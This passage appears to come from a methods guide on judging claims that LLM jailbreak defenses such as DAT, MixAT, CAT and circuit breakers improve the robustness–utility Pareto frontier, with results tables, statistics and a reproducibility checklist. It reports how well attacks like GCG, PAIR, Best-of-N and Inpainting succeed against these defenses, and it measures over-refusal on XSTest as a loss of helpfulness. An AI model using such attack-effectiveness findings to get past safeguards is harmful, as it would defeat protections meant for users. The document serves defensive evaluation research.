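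Dékány and colleagues chose their default mix partly because robustness on HarmBench's test behaviors looked better and more stable around it, though to their credit they did not pick the mix with the lowest ASR. Zou and colleagues chose their hyperparameters using attacks on HarmBench's validation behaviors, which are intended for that purpose.

### Why scores do not transfer between papers

Copying a rival's score from another paper instead of rerunning the method is unsafe because results can differ between tests, even for the same model. The table shows this for PAIR, with attack success rates in percent and the main differences between the tests.

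| | *MIXAT* | Zou and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 59.9 | not tested |
| Undefended Llama 3 8B | 67.5 | 18.7 | 30.0 |
| Behaviors | 40 from HarmBench | HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Model that writes the attacks | Mixtral 8x7B | probably Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| Search | 20 lines of 3 attempts | probably HarmBench's default | 1 line of 20 attempts |
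| Final judge | HarmBench's | HarmBench's, checked by hand | StrongREJECT |

The two R2D2 scores almost certainly come from the same weights. Dékány and colleagues name the public release, and three of the people who wrote the circuit breakers paper had also worked on HarmBench, which introduced R2D2. (Zou and colleagues list R2D2 under Mistral's chat model, although its training did not start from that model.) In Xhonneux and colleagues' chart, PAIR also succeeds against R2D2 60% of the time, so the 7.5% score is the outlier.

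Dékány and colleagues' version of PAIR did far better than Zou and colleagues' against undefended Llama 3, at 67.5% to 18.7%. So their lower result against R2D2 can't be explained by a version that was weaker overall, which would have done worse against both models. Whatever caused the difference must have affected R2D2 differently from Llama.

The choice of requests could change which method looks more robust. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR on the first 40 HarmBench requests and on 40 harmful requests from XSTest. Its success rate against R2D2 was 7.5% on HarmBench and 87.5% on XSTest, and against the released CAT model it was 42.5% on HarmBench and 0% on XSTest. R2D2 therefore looks much more robust than CAT on HarmBench but much less robust on XSTest. The first 40 HarmBench requests may also not represent the rest, because Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeed considerably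 more often on requests that come with a passage of context than on standard ones.

The chat template is another likely cause, given how much it changed R2D2's MMLU score. Other differences probably matter less. Both teams used HarmBench's judge for the final score, but they used different models to rate attempts during the search. Dékány and colleagues used GPT-4o, while HarmBench's version of PAIR uses Mixtral, and the two may favor different prompts. Removing 4-bit compression raised PAIR's success against CAT by 10 points, far less than the 52-point gap for R2D2. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so behaviors and template are only the most likely causes.

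#### The same model on XSTest

Utility scores transfer no better. *MIXAT* and Hu and colleagues both report XSTest compliance for three models based on Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| | *MIXAT* | Hu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Targeted LAT, released | 63.6 | 44.4 | 19.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 47.6 | 45.6 | 2.0 |

Both papers name the same public releases of the undefended model and of LAT. They probably also used the same prompts, since Hu and colleagues' XSTest scores are all multiples of 0.4%, as expected with 250 requests. Compression is an unlikely cause, because undefended Zephyr scored 98.8% with and without it.

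That leaves the prompt format and the scoring rule. Dékány and colleagues only checked whether a reply was a refusal. Hu and colleagues say they followed the standard protocol. If that protocol used a judge that marks down partial refusals or evasive answers, scores would be lower, especially for models that often hedge.

The difference between the two columns ranges from 2 to 32 points, so no simple correction converts one into the other. The ranking also changes. LAT's compliance rate is 16 points higher than MixAT's in the first column and 1.2 points lower in the second, although the second gap is only three requests. Combining the undefended score from *MIXAT* with DAT's 46.4% from Hu and colleagues would suggest that DAT lowers compliance by 51.6 points, but the reduction within Hu and colleagues' own table is 19.6 points.

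Measuring each model's change from the undefended model in the same paper is safer than comparing raw scores across papers, but these changes can also differ between papers. The released LAT model lowered PAIR's success rate by 47.5 points in one paper and by 15 in the other.

### How Hu and colleagues tuned DAT and its rival

Hu and colleagues took more care over fairness than most. They trained their own version of CAT, the closest rival to DAT, and say they tuned all hyperparameters on CAT and then transferred them to DAT. They also say they matched the number of parameter updates and the optimizer settings across the models they trained. Because DAT runs with settings chosen for CAT, better tuning would not explain a win for DAT.

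The hyperparameter tables in the same paper do not quite match this description.

| | CAT, Llama 3 8B | DAT, Llama 3 8B | CAT, Qwen 2.5 14B | DAT, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Utility weight | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attack steps in training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Every model trained for six epochs (passes through its training data). Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates per epoch, so CAT and DAT could have the same total number of updates only if CAT had twice as many training examples. The tables may contain an error, or Hu and colleagues may have adjusted DAT after the transfer. If they did adjust it, the protocol protects CAT less than the description suggests.

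On Llama, DAT's higher utility weight should make it more helpful and less robust, so the weight doesn't obviously favor DAT. The two models have the same XSTest compliance, 46.4%, and nearly identical scores on the other utility tests, which makes their robustness unusually easy to compare. The worst-case ASR is 88% for CAT and 36% for DAT, and differences in learning rate or batch size are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

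The comparison on Qwen is less even. DAT trained against an attack with twice as many steps, which should make it more robust. It also complied with fewer XSTest prompts than CAT (46.4% compared with 54.4%), so part of its advantage in worst-case ASR (18% compared with 93%) may come from refusing more readily.

Hu and colleagues also changed CAT. They replaced its loss on harmless conversations with a KL penalty, removed its cut-offs and lifted the limit on perturbation size. They made the first two changes because they improved the balance of utility and robustness, and the third to have fewer settings to tune. DAT uses the same modified version, so the experiment isolates the effect of the new prompts. The modified CAT is probably a stronger rival than the version Xhonneux and colleagues published, but it is a different method, so its score provides little evidence about the original.

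Two other choices favor DAT. Matching the number of updates leaves out the work of generating and scoring DAT's 100,000 candidate prompts, which CAT doesn't need. DAT also trains on prompts from Inpainting, the attack that accounts for nearly all of CAT's failures.

Hu and colleagues used released weights for LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT with GCG. This avoids the risk of retraining those methods badly, but their developers chose the data, training length and settings with other attacks in mind. The results show that DAT's finished model resists this set of attacks better, but not how MixAT would do with the same data and the same amount of tuning.

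### When the benchmark is in the training data

*Benchmark contamination* occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. The score then partly measures memorization. Suppose half of a test's harmless requests were in the training data, and the model answers 95% of those but only 60% of the new ones. It will score 77.5%, higher than a rival that answers 70% of both, even though the rival is more helpful on new requests.

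Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers, a rival to DAT, with XSTest in the *retain set*, the examples on which training tries to leave the model's behavior unchanged. Hu and colleagues later measured XSTest compliance of 67.2% for the circuit-breaker model, 66.0% for undefended Llama 3 and 46.4% for DAT. They argue, correctly, that the circuit-breaker score probably reflects this training and can't be meaningfully compared with the others. But without that score, we still don't know whether circuit breakers refuse as often as DAT does. Finding out would take a test of over-refusal that none of the methods trained on.

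Contamination can also make a defense look more robust than it is. Zou and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing training examples that resembled HarmBench's standard behaviors. They measured resemblance with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, so a reworded version of a test request can pass the filter. HarmBench's own rule is stricter and forbids tuning on behaviors that are "semantically identical" to test items. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, robustness in a category depended largely on how close the training data was to it in subject.

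Overlap between training and test data distorts a comparison less when both methods share it. MixAT and CAT train on the same harmful requests, which resemble HarmBench's, so testing on HarmBench may make both look more robust than they are without favoring either.

Readers can sometimes calculate how much overlap between training and test data could matter. As many as 27 of the 100 JailbreakBench test behaviors may overlap with DAT's HarmBench training data. At least one attack succeeded against DAT on 36 behaviors and against MixAT with GCG on 77. The assumption least favorable to DAT is that it resisted all 27 overlapping behaviors and MixAT failed on all of them. On the other 73, DAT would then have a worst-case ASR of 36/73, or 49%, and MixAT 50/73, or 68%. DAT would still lead, so copied test items can't explain its whole advantage, though similar subjects in the training data might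 contribute to it.

### Checks from the paper and the code

A reader can check much of this without a GPU:

- **Find the exact weights.** Papers often list the repository for each model in an appendix. If the authors retrained a rival whose weights were available, look for a row with the released version.
- **Compare the undefended model's scores across papers.** If they differ as much as the XSTest scores for Llama 3 do, no score from one paper belongs in a table with scores from the other.
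- **Look up the rival's results in its own paper.** A much worse score in the new paper may reflect a stronger attack, but it may also come from a failed retraining or the wrong template.
- **Compare the hyperparameter tables with the text.** The configuration files in the code may settle a disagreement. Multiplying training examples by epochs and dividing by batch size gives the number of updates.
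- **Count the attempts.** An ablation table shows how many settings the authors tried for their own method. See whether the rival got as many, and whether the authors chose between them on validation behaviors.
- **Read the evaluation script.** It should apply the same template, system message, precision and reply length to every model, unless a rival's documentation asks for something else.
- **Search the training data for the test.** Look in the harmless examples as well as the harmful ones, because XSTest was in the former.
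- **Give the rival its best row.** Where a paper lists several versions of a rival, repeat the comparison with each. MixAT's higher robustness on Llama 3 survives this, and so does its lower compliance.

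## Checking a results table for Pareto dominance

A reader can check a claim of Pareto dominance with only the published results table and some arithmetic. For example, the main table in Hu and colleagues' paper on distributional adversarial training (DAT) covers 100 test behaviors, five attacks and four utility tests. These are its results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. Lower is better for the attacks and the worst case, and higher is better for the utility tests on the right.

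| | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 53.3 |
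| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Sampled prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 |

"Sampled prompts only" is DAT without its embedding attacks. The direct attack sends each of the 100 plain requests 1,000 times, so CAT's 0% means the judge counted none of the 100,000 replies as a success.

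### Comparing column by column

DAT's worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is 52 points lower than CAT's, and DAT matches or slightly beats CAT on all four utility tests. But GCG succeeded on 8 behaviors against DAT and 4 against CAT, and direct requests succeeded on 2 against DAT and none against CAT. So DAT dominates CAT if worst-case ASR is the only measure of robustness, but neither dominates if each attack is counted separately.

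The threat model should determine which measures count. Worst-case ASR is appropriate when an attacker can run all five attacks. A company worried mainly about ordinary users resending the same request should look at the direct column, where CAT did slightly better.

DAT matches or beats targeted LAT in every column except the direct one, where it is worse by one behavior. It also has a far lower worst-case ASR than MixAT with GCG, but MixAT scores 1.4 points higher on the easy ARC questions, which is enough to rule out dominance under the strict definition.

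Neither DAT nor circuit breakers Pareto-dominates the other, even without XSTest, which Hu and colleagues suggest ignoring because circuit breakers were trained on it. Circuit breakers also lead on both sets of ARC questions, by 0.2 and 1.2 points, and GCG succeeded against them on only 3 behaviors.

The results for Qwen 2.5 14B are less favorable to DAT on utility.

| | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
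|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |

DAT has by far the lowest worst-case ASR, but it does worse than CAT on all four utility tests and has the lowest MMLU and ARC scores of the four models. It is therefore a trade-off rather than a Pareto improvement. Hu and colleagues call its utility "reasonable", and a developer might well accept the loss for so much robustness.

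### Which differences could be chance

A strict comparison treats a lead of one behavior the same as a lead of 52 points. Chouldechova and colleagues note that using a gap in attack success rate (ASR) as evidence about the systems themselves requires at least a significance test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives suitable formulas. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. The *standard error* estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a share $p$ of $n$ questions, and for the difference between two independent scores, it is

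$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

When two methods are equally good, chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time. The table shows the formulas applied to four comparisons on Llama 3 8B.

| Comparison | Scores | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: DAT and MixAT | 8% and 4% | 3.3 points | 1.2 |
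| Worst case: DAT and MixAT | 36% and 77% | 6.4 points | 6.4 |
| XSTest: DAT and MixAT | 46.4% and 45.6% | 4.5 points | 0.2 |
| XSTest: DAT and circuit breakers | 46.4% and 67.2% | 4.3 points | 4.8 |

DAT's lead in worst-case ASR is therefore far too large to be sampling error, but its deficit on GCG could easily be. On Qwen, two of DAT's four losses to CAT are fairly clear. If Hu and colleagues used the full public test sets, the gap is 3.7 standard errors on the easy ARC questions and 2.8 on MMLU, but only 1.8 on XSTest and 1.1 on the harder ARC questions.

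The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. For CAT's 0% on direct requests, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. An attack that succeeds on 3% of behaviors in general would still fail on all 100 in a sample about one time in twenty.

#### Why a paired test is better

These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both models faced the same 100 behaviors. Some behaviors are easier to break than others on almost any model, and a *paired test* removes this shared variation by comparing the models one behavior at a time. Let $b$ be the number of behaviors broken only with DAT, and $c$ the number broken only with the rival. Then

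$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Finding the exact values of $b$ and $c$ requires the result for each behavior, but the totals limit the possible values of $b$ and $c$. For GCG, if the 4 behaviors broken with MixAT are among the 8 broken with DAT, then $b=4$, $c=0$ and the gap is 2.0 standard errors. If the two sets don't overlap, then $b=8$, $c=4$ and the gap is 1.2 standard errors.

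Even with full overlap, the evidence is weak. If the methods were equally good, each of the four behaviors on which they differ would be like a coin flip, and all four would favor the same method 12.5% of the time. For worst-case ASR, the gap is 4.9 to 8.3 standard errors, depending on the overlap, so the lack of detailed results doesn't matter there.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that pairing lets a test detect smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two models that each get about half the questions right only if it is at least 11 points. A paired test lowers this minimum to 8 points. Averaging several answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because it reduces the noise from a model's answers varying between runs. Running each attack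 several times would help similarly in a jailbreak test.

By Miller's method for planning sample sizes, a paired test would need between about 190 and 580 behaviors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 8% and 4%. JailbreakBench has 100, so tables built on it can show that a defense fails badly but can't reliably rank defenses that are all broken less than 10% of the time.

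#### Errors that the formula leaves out

Standard errors account only for the choice of test questions, but results vary for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, DAT's lead over MixAT would shrink from 6.4 standard errors to between 2.6 and 3.9, which is still probably not due to chance.

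Random variation between training runs matters more for the utility scores. MixAT's XSTest compliance had a standard deviation of 12.8 points across training runs. If compliance varied as much for DAT and CAT, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the eight-point gap between them on Qwen would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

### What "no loss of capability" requires

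Researchers often support the claim that a method loses no utility by reporting that a utility score barely changed or that the change was not statistically significant. Neither result is enough, because a small test can miss a large loss.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found this problem in another field, the compression of language models to make them smaller. Developers often describe the compressed model as equivalent to the original, but none of the 16 such claims Singh examined stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

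Medical researchers have a standard way to do this, which starts with choosing a *non-inferiority margin*, $\Delta$, the largest loss they are willing to treat as unimportant. *Through the looking glass*, an explainer on clinical trials, describes how they then calculate a confidence interval for the new treatment's result minus the old one's. If the lower end of the interval is above $-\Delta$, the new treatment is *non-inferior*. If the lower end is also above zero, the new treatment is better. Testing in this order requires no correction for making two tests.

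The same calculation works for DAT on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval, calculated without pairing and assuming full test sets. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test | DAT minus undefended | Lower limit | DAT minus CAT | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | −19.6 | −26.8 | 0.0 | −7.3 |
| MMLU | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| ARC, easy | −0.2 | −2.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
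| ARC, challenge | −0.9 | −4.3 | +0.1 | −3.3 |

DAT is non-inferior to the undefended model on MMLU with a margin of one point, and on all three tests of knowledge and reasoning with a margin of five. It fails on XSTest at any sensible margin. DAT and CAT have identical XSTest scores, but these scores are compatible with a true loss of seven points for DAT. A paired test would probably narrow the intervals for all of these comparisons.

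#### From one measure to a Pareto claim

Tamhane (2004), in *A superiority-equivalence approach to one-sided tests on multiple endpoints in clinical trials*, extends the idea to several measures at once. The new treatment must be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. With a separate margin $\Delta_m$ for each measure $m$, this gives a version of Pareto dominance that researchers can test statistically:

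$$z_m(a)-z_m(b)>-\Delta_m\ \text{ for all } m,\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{m^*}(a)-z_{m^*}(b)>0\ \text{ for some } m^*.$$

(Tamhane also allows a minimum size for the improvement.)

The requirement to pass on every measure needs no correction for multiple tests. If a method is worse by more than the margin on even one measure, it has at most a 5% chance of passing on that measure, and so at most a 5% chance of passing on all of them. The requirement to be better on at least one measure does need a correction, because each extra measure gives the method another chance to appear better by chance alone.

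The drawback is that good methods will often fail. If a method causes no loss, and each of four independent tests is large enough to confirm this 80% of the time, the method passes all four only 41% of the time.

The test therefore has to be large. Singh gives the number of questions needed as

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh presents this as the size at which a two-sided equivalence test has an 80% chance of passing if there is no true difference. For that test the chance is actually about 60%, but the formula is correct for the one-sided test used here.

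Compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions. At that rate, a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a one-point margin four times as many. MMLU has about 14,000, which is enough for either. XSTest has only 250 harmless requests, enough for a margin of about six points at the same rate of disagreement. Adversarial training probably changes a model's refusals more than compression changes its answers, so the margin would probably have to be wider. A larger set of harmless requests, such as OR-Bench, is better suited.

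Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results, since any loss will fall within a wide enough margin. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on steering AI agents, tests for equivalence within seven points, as a reviewer suggested. It calls the result exploratory because the margin was set after the main results.

Margins also favor the new method. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, point out that a new drug can pass a non-inferiority test while being slightly worse than the old one, and can also be called superior when it is only slightly better. Small losses can add up over successive comparisons. If five defenses each score two points lower than the one before, starting from the undefended model, each could pass with a margin slightly above two points, but the last would be ten points worse than the undefended model. At least one comparison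 should therefore be with that model.

### Removing one attack at a time

Recalculating worst-case ASR without each attack in turn shows whether it depends on a single attack. On Llama, removing any one of GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N or direct requests hardly changes the comparison. MixAT's worst-case ASR stays at 77%, and DAT's is between 32% and 36%.

Inpainting needs to be examined separately because it generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. It is therefore a held-out attack for the rival methods but not for DAT, even though the behaviors are mostly different.

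The published table doesn't give the worst-case ASR for the other four attacks, but the individual rates put limits on it:

$$\max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a\;\le\;\text{worst-case ASR}\;\le\;\sum_a \mathrm{ASR}_a.$$

For DAT on Llama, the four rates are 8%, 8%, 0% and 2%, so the worst-case ASR is between 8% and 18%. For MixAT, the rates are 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, so the worst-case ASR is between 4% and 10%. As with the three Claude models, the lower limit assumes that the attacks overlap completely, and the upper limit assumes that they don't overlap at all.

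| Worst-case ASR without Inpainting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| DAT | 8% to 18% | 5% to 8% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% to 10% | 5% to 7% |
| CAT | 13% to 17% | 14% to 34% |
| Targeted LAT | 15% to 25% | not tested |
| Circuit breakers | 56% to 81% | not tested |

Without Inpainting, DAT's 41-point lead over MixAT on Llama shrinks to two points at best, and DAT could be as many as 14 points behind. On Qwen the two methods are practically tied. DAT still leads circuit breakers on Llama and CAT on Qwen, so not all of its advantage comes from Inpainting.

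DAT's large lead over MixAT therefore comes from one attack that closely resembles DAT's own training. The lead is still real, and developers have good reason to want protection against inpainting, which needs no access to the target model and succeeded on 77% of behaviors against MixAT. But the table provides no evidence that DAT resists *other* unfamiliar attacks better than MixAT does. Translating requests or putting them in the past tense, which Hu and colleagues mention as weaknesses of earlier defenses, would have been a useful held-out test.

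The same rule should apply to MixAT, because this version trained on GCG suffixes and on paraphrases much like those PAIR generates. Excluding GCG and PAIR as well leaves only Best-of-N and direct requests. DAT's worst-case ASR on Llama would then be 2%, and MixAT's would be 2% or 3%. So the attacks that resemble neither method's training don't show a clear difference between them.

### Tracing a frontier by varying a setting

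Most methods have a setting that trades robustness for utility, but a results table normally shows each method at only one value of it. Running a method at several values and plotting the results shows its frontier. To find the frontier, one sorts the points from most to least useful and keeps each one that is more robust than all those before it.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, describe a defense with a setting that a developer can change after training. A small classifier reads the model's hidden state $h$ as it writes and gives it a score $b(h)$, which is negative if the state looks unsafe. In that case, the defense makes the smallest correction to the model's next step $u$ that satisfies

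$$\nabla b(h)^{\top}u+\alpha\, b(h)\ge 0.$$

Here $\nabla b(h)^{\top}u$ is how quickly the step raises the score. A larger $\alpha$ requires the score to recover faster, so the correction must be stronger.

The table shows their results for Qwen2 1.5B, a small model, in percent. The XSTest figures here are refusal rates, so lower is better. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Nine fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
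|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 66.5 | 45.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

The classifier was trained on responses to the nine fixed attacks. At the weakest setting, those attacks had an ASR of 0.2%, with hardly any extra refusals. The adaptive attack, which was held out of training, had an ASR of 56.8% at the same setting.

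On the adaptive attack and XSTest, the settings from 0.001 to 0.3 form a Pareto frontier, where each increase in robustness also increases refusals. Moving from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the attack's success rate but doubles refusals. The two strongest settings are worse than 0.3 on both measures. Some of these differences are noise, since refusals at 0.1 had a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

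The GSM8K score falls by almost half even at the weakest setting and then declines slowly. Three other methods that also edit hidden states scored between 12% and 13% on this model, so the initial drop may come from something the methods share, such as the test setup.

A full sweep also helps readers check how researchers chose the operating point in their main table. Tran and colleagues say they used 0.01, but for three of the four models the main table's scores match those for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral 8B, compared with 20% in the main table. Its success rate was 19% instead of 2% on Llama 2 7B, and 73% instead of 53% on Gemma 2 9B, where the undefended model's rate was 70%.

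As $\alpha$ rose a thousandfold on Gemma, the adaptive attack's success rate stayed between 53% and 73% with no clear trend. A setting that trades utility for robustness on one model may reduce utility on another without making it more robust.

#### DAT's frontier

Hu and colleagues traced DAT's frontier on Llama 3 8B by varying its utility weight and number of attack steps, then plotting robustness to Inpainting (100 minus the ASR) against XSTest compliance. Even when tuned to comply almost as often as the original model, DAT was as robust as earlier adversarial training methods.

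Testing several settings makes it unlikely that DAT's advantage comes only from one lucky setting. It also answers the objection that DAT is robust only because it refuses more. But the plot covers only Inpainting, so it can't show whether DAT keeps its advantage against attacks it did not train on.

The main table shows that these two axes can be misleading. DAT scores 68 on robustness to Inpainting and 46.4 on XSTest. A simpler version, trained on sampled prompts without embedding attacks, scores 77 and 53.6, so it would dominate DAT on this plot. But the Best-of-N attack succeeded on 88% of behaviors against the simpler version and on none against DAT. Plotting worst-case robustness would have avoided this problem, because DAT scores 64 on that measure and the simpler version scores 12.

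Straight lines between the points of a frontier can also mislead, because a developer may not be able to reach the balances in between. For example, if a developer sends each request at random to one of two models, an attacker who tries repeatedly will soon reach the weaker one, so the mixture's worst-case robustness is close to that of the weaker model.

### Comparing whole frontiers

The simplest way to compare two frontiers is at matched utility, which means tuning both methods until they comply with the same share of harmless requests and then comparing their robustness. DAT and CAT happen to have matching utility on Llama but not on Qwen, so differences in robustness on Qwen may partly reflect how readily the models refuse.

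DAT's own results may include an example of this. Inpainting succeeded against it 32% of the time in the main table but 22% in an experiment that varied the number of training prompts, even though both models trained on 16 prompts per behavior. Compliance was only around 40% in that experiment, so more refusals may explain part of the difference. Sampling error could explain the rest, since the whole gap is only 1.6 standard errors.

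Methods that match on XSTest may still differ on ARC or in the quality of their answers. The match is also approximate, because a compliance rate near 46% on 250 requests has a standard error of about three points. Researchers should choose the matching settings on one set of harmless requests and report results on another. Otherwise, they may select settings that matched by luck.

#### Hypervolume

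*Hypervolume* reduces a whole frontier to one number. For two measures, it is the area of the region that the frontier dominates, down to a chosen *reference point* $r$:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S;r)=\text{area of }\bigcup_{s\in S}\{z:\ r\le z\le s\},$$

where $S$ is the set of results and the inequalities apply to both measures. A single result covers a rectangle with one corner at $r$ and the opposite corner at the result. With three or more measures, the area becomes a volume.

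If one frontier dominates another, its hypervolume is at least as large for any reference point, but a method can have a larger hypervolume without dominating anything. The ranking can also change with the reference point. The invented methods A and B from the beginning have robustness of 80 and 60 and utility of 70 and 90. Measured from zero on both axes, A has the larger hypervolume, at 5,600 to B's 5,400. If the reference point moves to a utility of 50, B has the larger one, at 2,400 to A's 1,600.

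| Reference point (robustness, utility) | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 60 × 90 = 5,400 |
| (0, 50) | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 60 × 40 = 2,400 |
| (50, 0) | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 10 × 90 = 900 |

A wins narrowly when the reference point is zero on both measures. If a model with utility below 50 is useless, then 50 is a natural reference point for utility, and B wins by a wide margin. The reference point reflects a judgment about the worst acceptable result, so researchers should choose it in advance and explain their choice.

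On a linear scale, reducing an ASR from 1% to 0.1% adds almost nothing to the area, even though it makes successful attacks ten times rarer. Testing more settings can raise a method's hypervolume through noise alone and can never lower it, so each method should get the same number of runs.

### Choosing the axes

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as a rival, and researchers compare them on $k$ independent measures. Noise decides each comparison, so the new method has an even chance of winning on each one. It wins on all of them with probability

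$$2^{-k}.$$

This probability is 25% for two measures, but only 0.2% for the nine separate measures in Hu and colleagues' table. So apparent dominance on two measures is weak evidence unless the gaps are large, while dominance on nine would be strong evidence.

It becomes even weaker if researchers choose the two axes after seeing the results. With five attacks and four utility tests, they can make 20 different plots of one attack against one utility test. The new method dominates on at least one plot if it wins on any attack and any utility test, which happens with probability

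$$\left(1-2^{-5}\right)\left(1-2^{-4}\right)\approx 91\%.$$

Even when the method has to beat five equally good rivals on the same plot, the chance is about 31%. Real measures are not independent, since a model that resists one attack often resists others. This makes a lucky win on every measure more likely. It also makes it less likely that at least one of many plots will show a lucky win, but that chance is still high.

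In the results for Llama 3 8B, whether DAT is a Pareto improvement depends on which attack and utility measures are compared. On worst-case ASR and MMLU, DAT beats the undefended model and all four rival defenses, so a plot with those axes would show a Pareto improvement over all of them. On GCG and the easy ARC questions, both MixAT and circuit breakers dominate DAT. For their plot, Hu and colleagues chose the attack most favorable to DAT, but their utility test was XSTest, where DAT loses the most compared with the undefended model. They also published all nine measures.

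Researchers can prevent this problem by specifying the axes, margins and comparison methods before they run the final tests. If they haven't, a reader can still count how many of the possible plots support the claim. The reader can also give the most weight to the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) over held-out attacks and to the utility test with the largest loss.

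## Circuit breakers: one Pareto claim and its retests

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced a defense called circuit breakers. They wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first convincing demonstration that a technique could "significantly advance the Pareto frontier of capability versus harmlessness for LLMs". They released their code and two trained models, and over the next twenty months at least eight groups retested those models or a related one called Cygnet. The models are all small and date from 2024 or earlier, but few claims of Pareto improvement have such a long public record.

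### How representation rerouting works

Unlike adversarial training, Zou and colleagues' method does not search for attacks. They reasoned that people can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but the model has to represent the harmful answer in its hidden states whatever the prompt. Training that makes those states useless should therefore also protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

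Their main technique, *representation rerouting*, uses two datasets. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful requests and replies written by a language model without safety training. The *retain set* contains text on which the model's behavior should not change, including UltraChat conversations and the XSTest prompts.

Llama 3 needed two adjustments because it already refused most harmful requests. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from its circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful replies, so that the text would produce the hidden states associated with compliance rather than refusal. They also added refusals to the retain set. Without these refusals, the model was more robust but less capable.

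Let $\mathrm{rep}_0(x)$ be the original model's hidden states for a text $x$, and $\mathrm{rep}_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. For harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the rerouting loss and the retain loss are

$$L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathrm{rep}_0(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_\theta(x_s)\big)\Big),\qquad L_r=\big\|\mathrm{rep}_0(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

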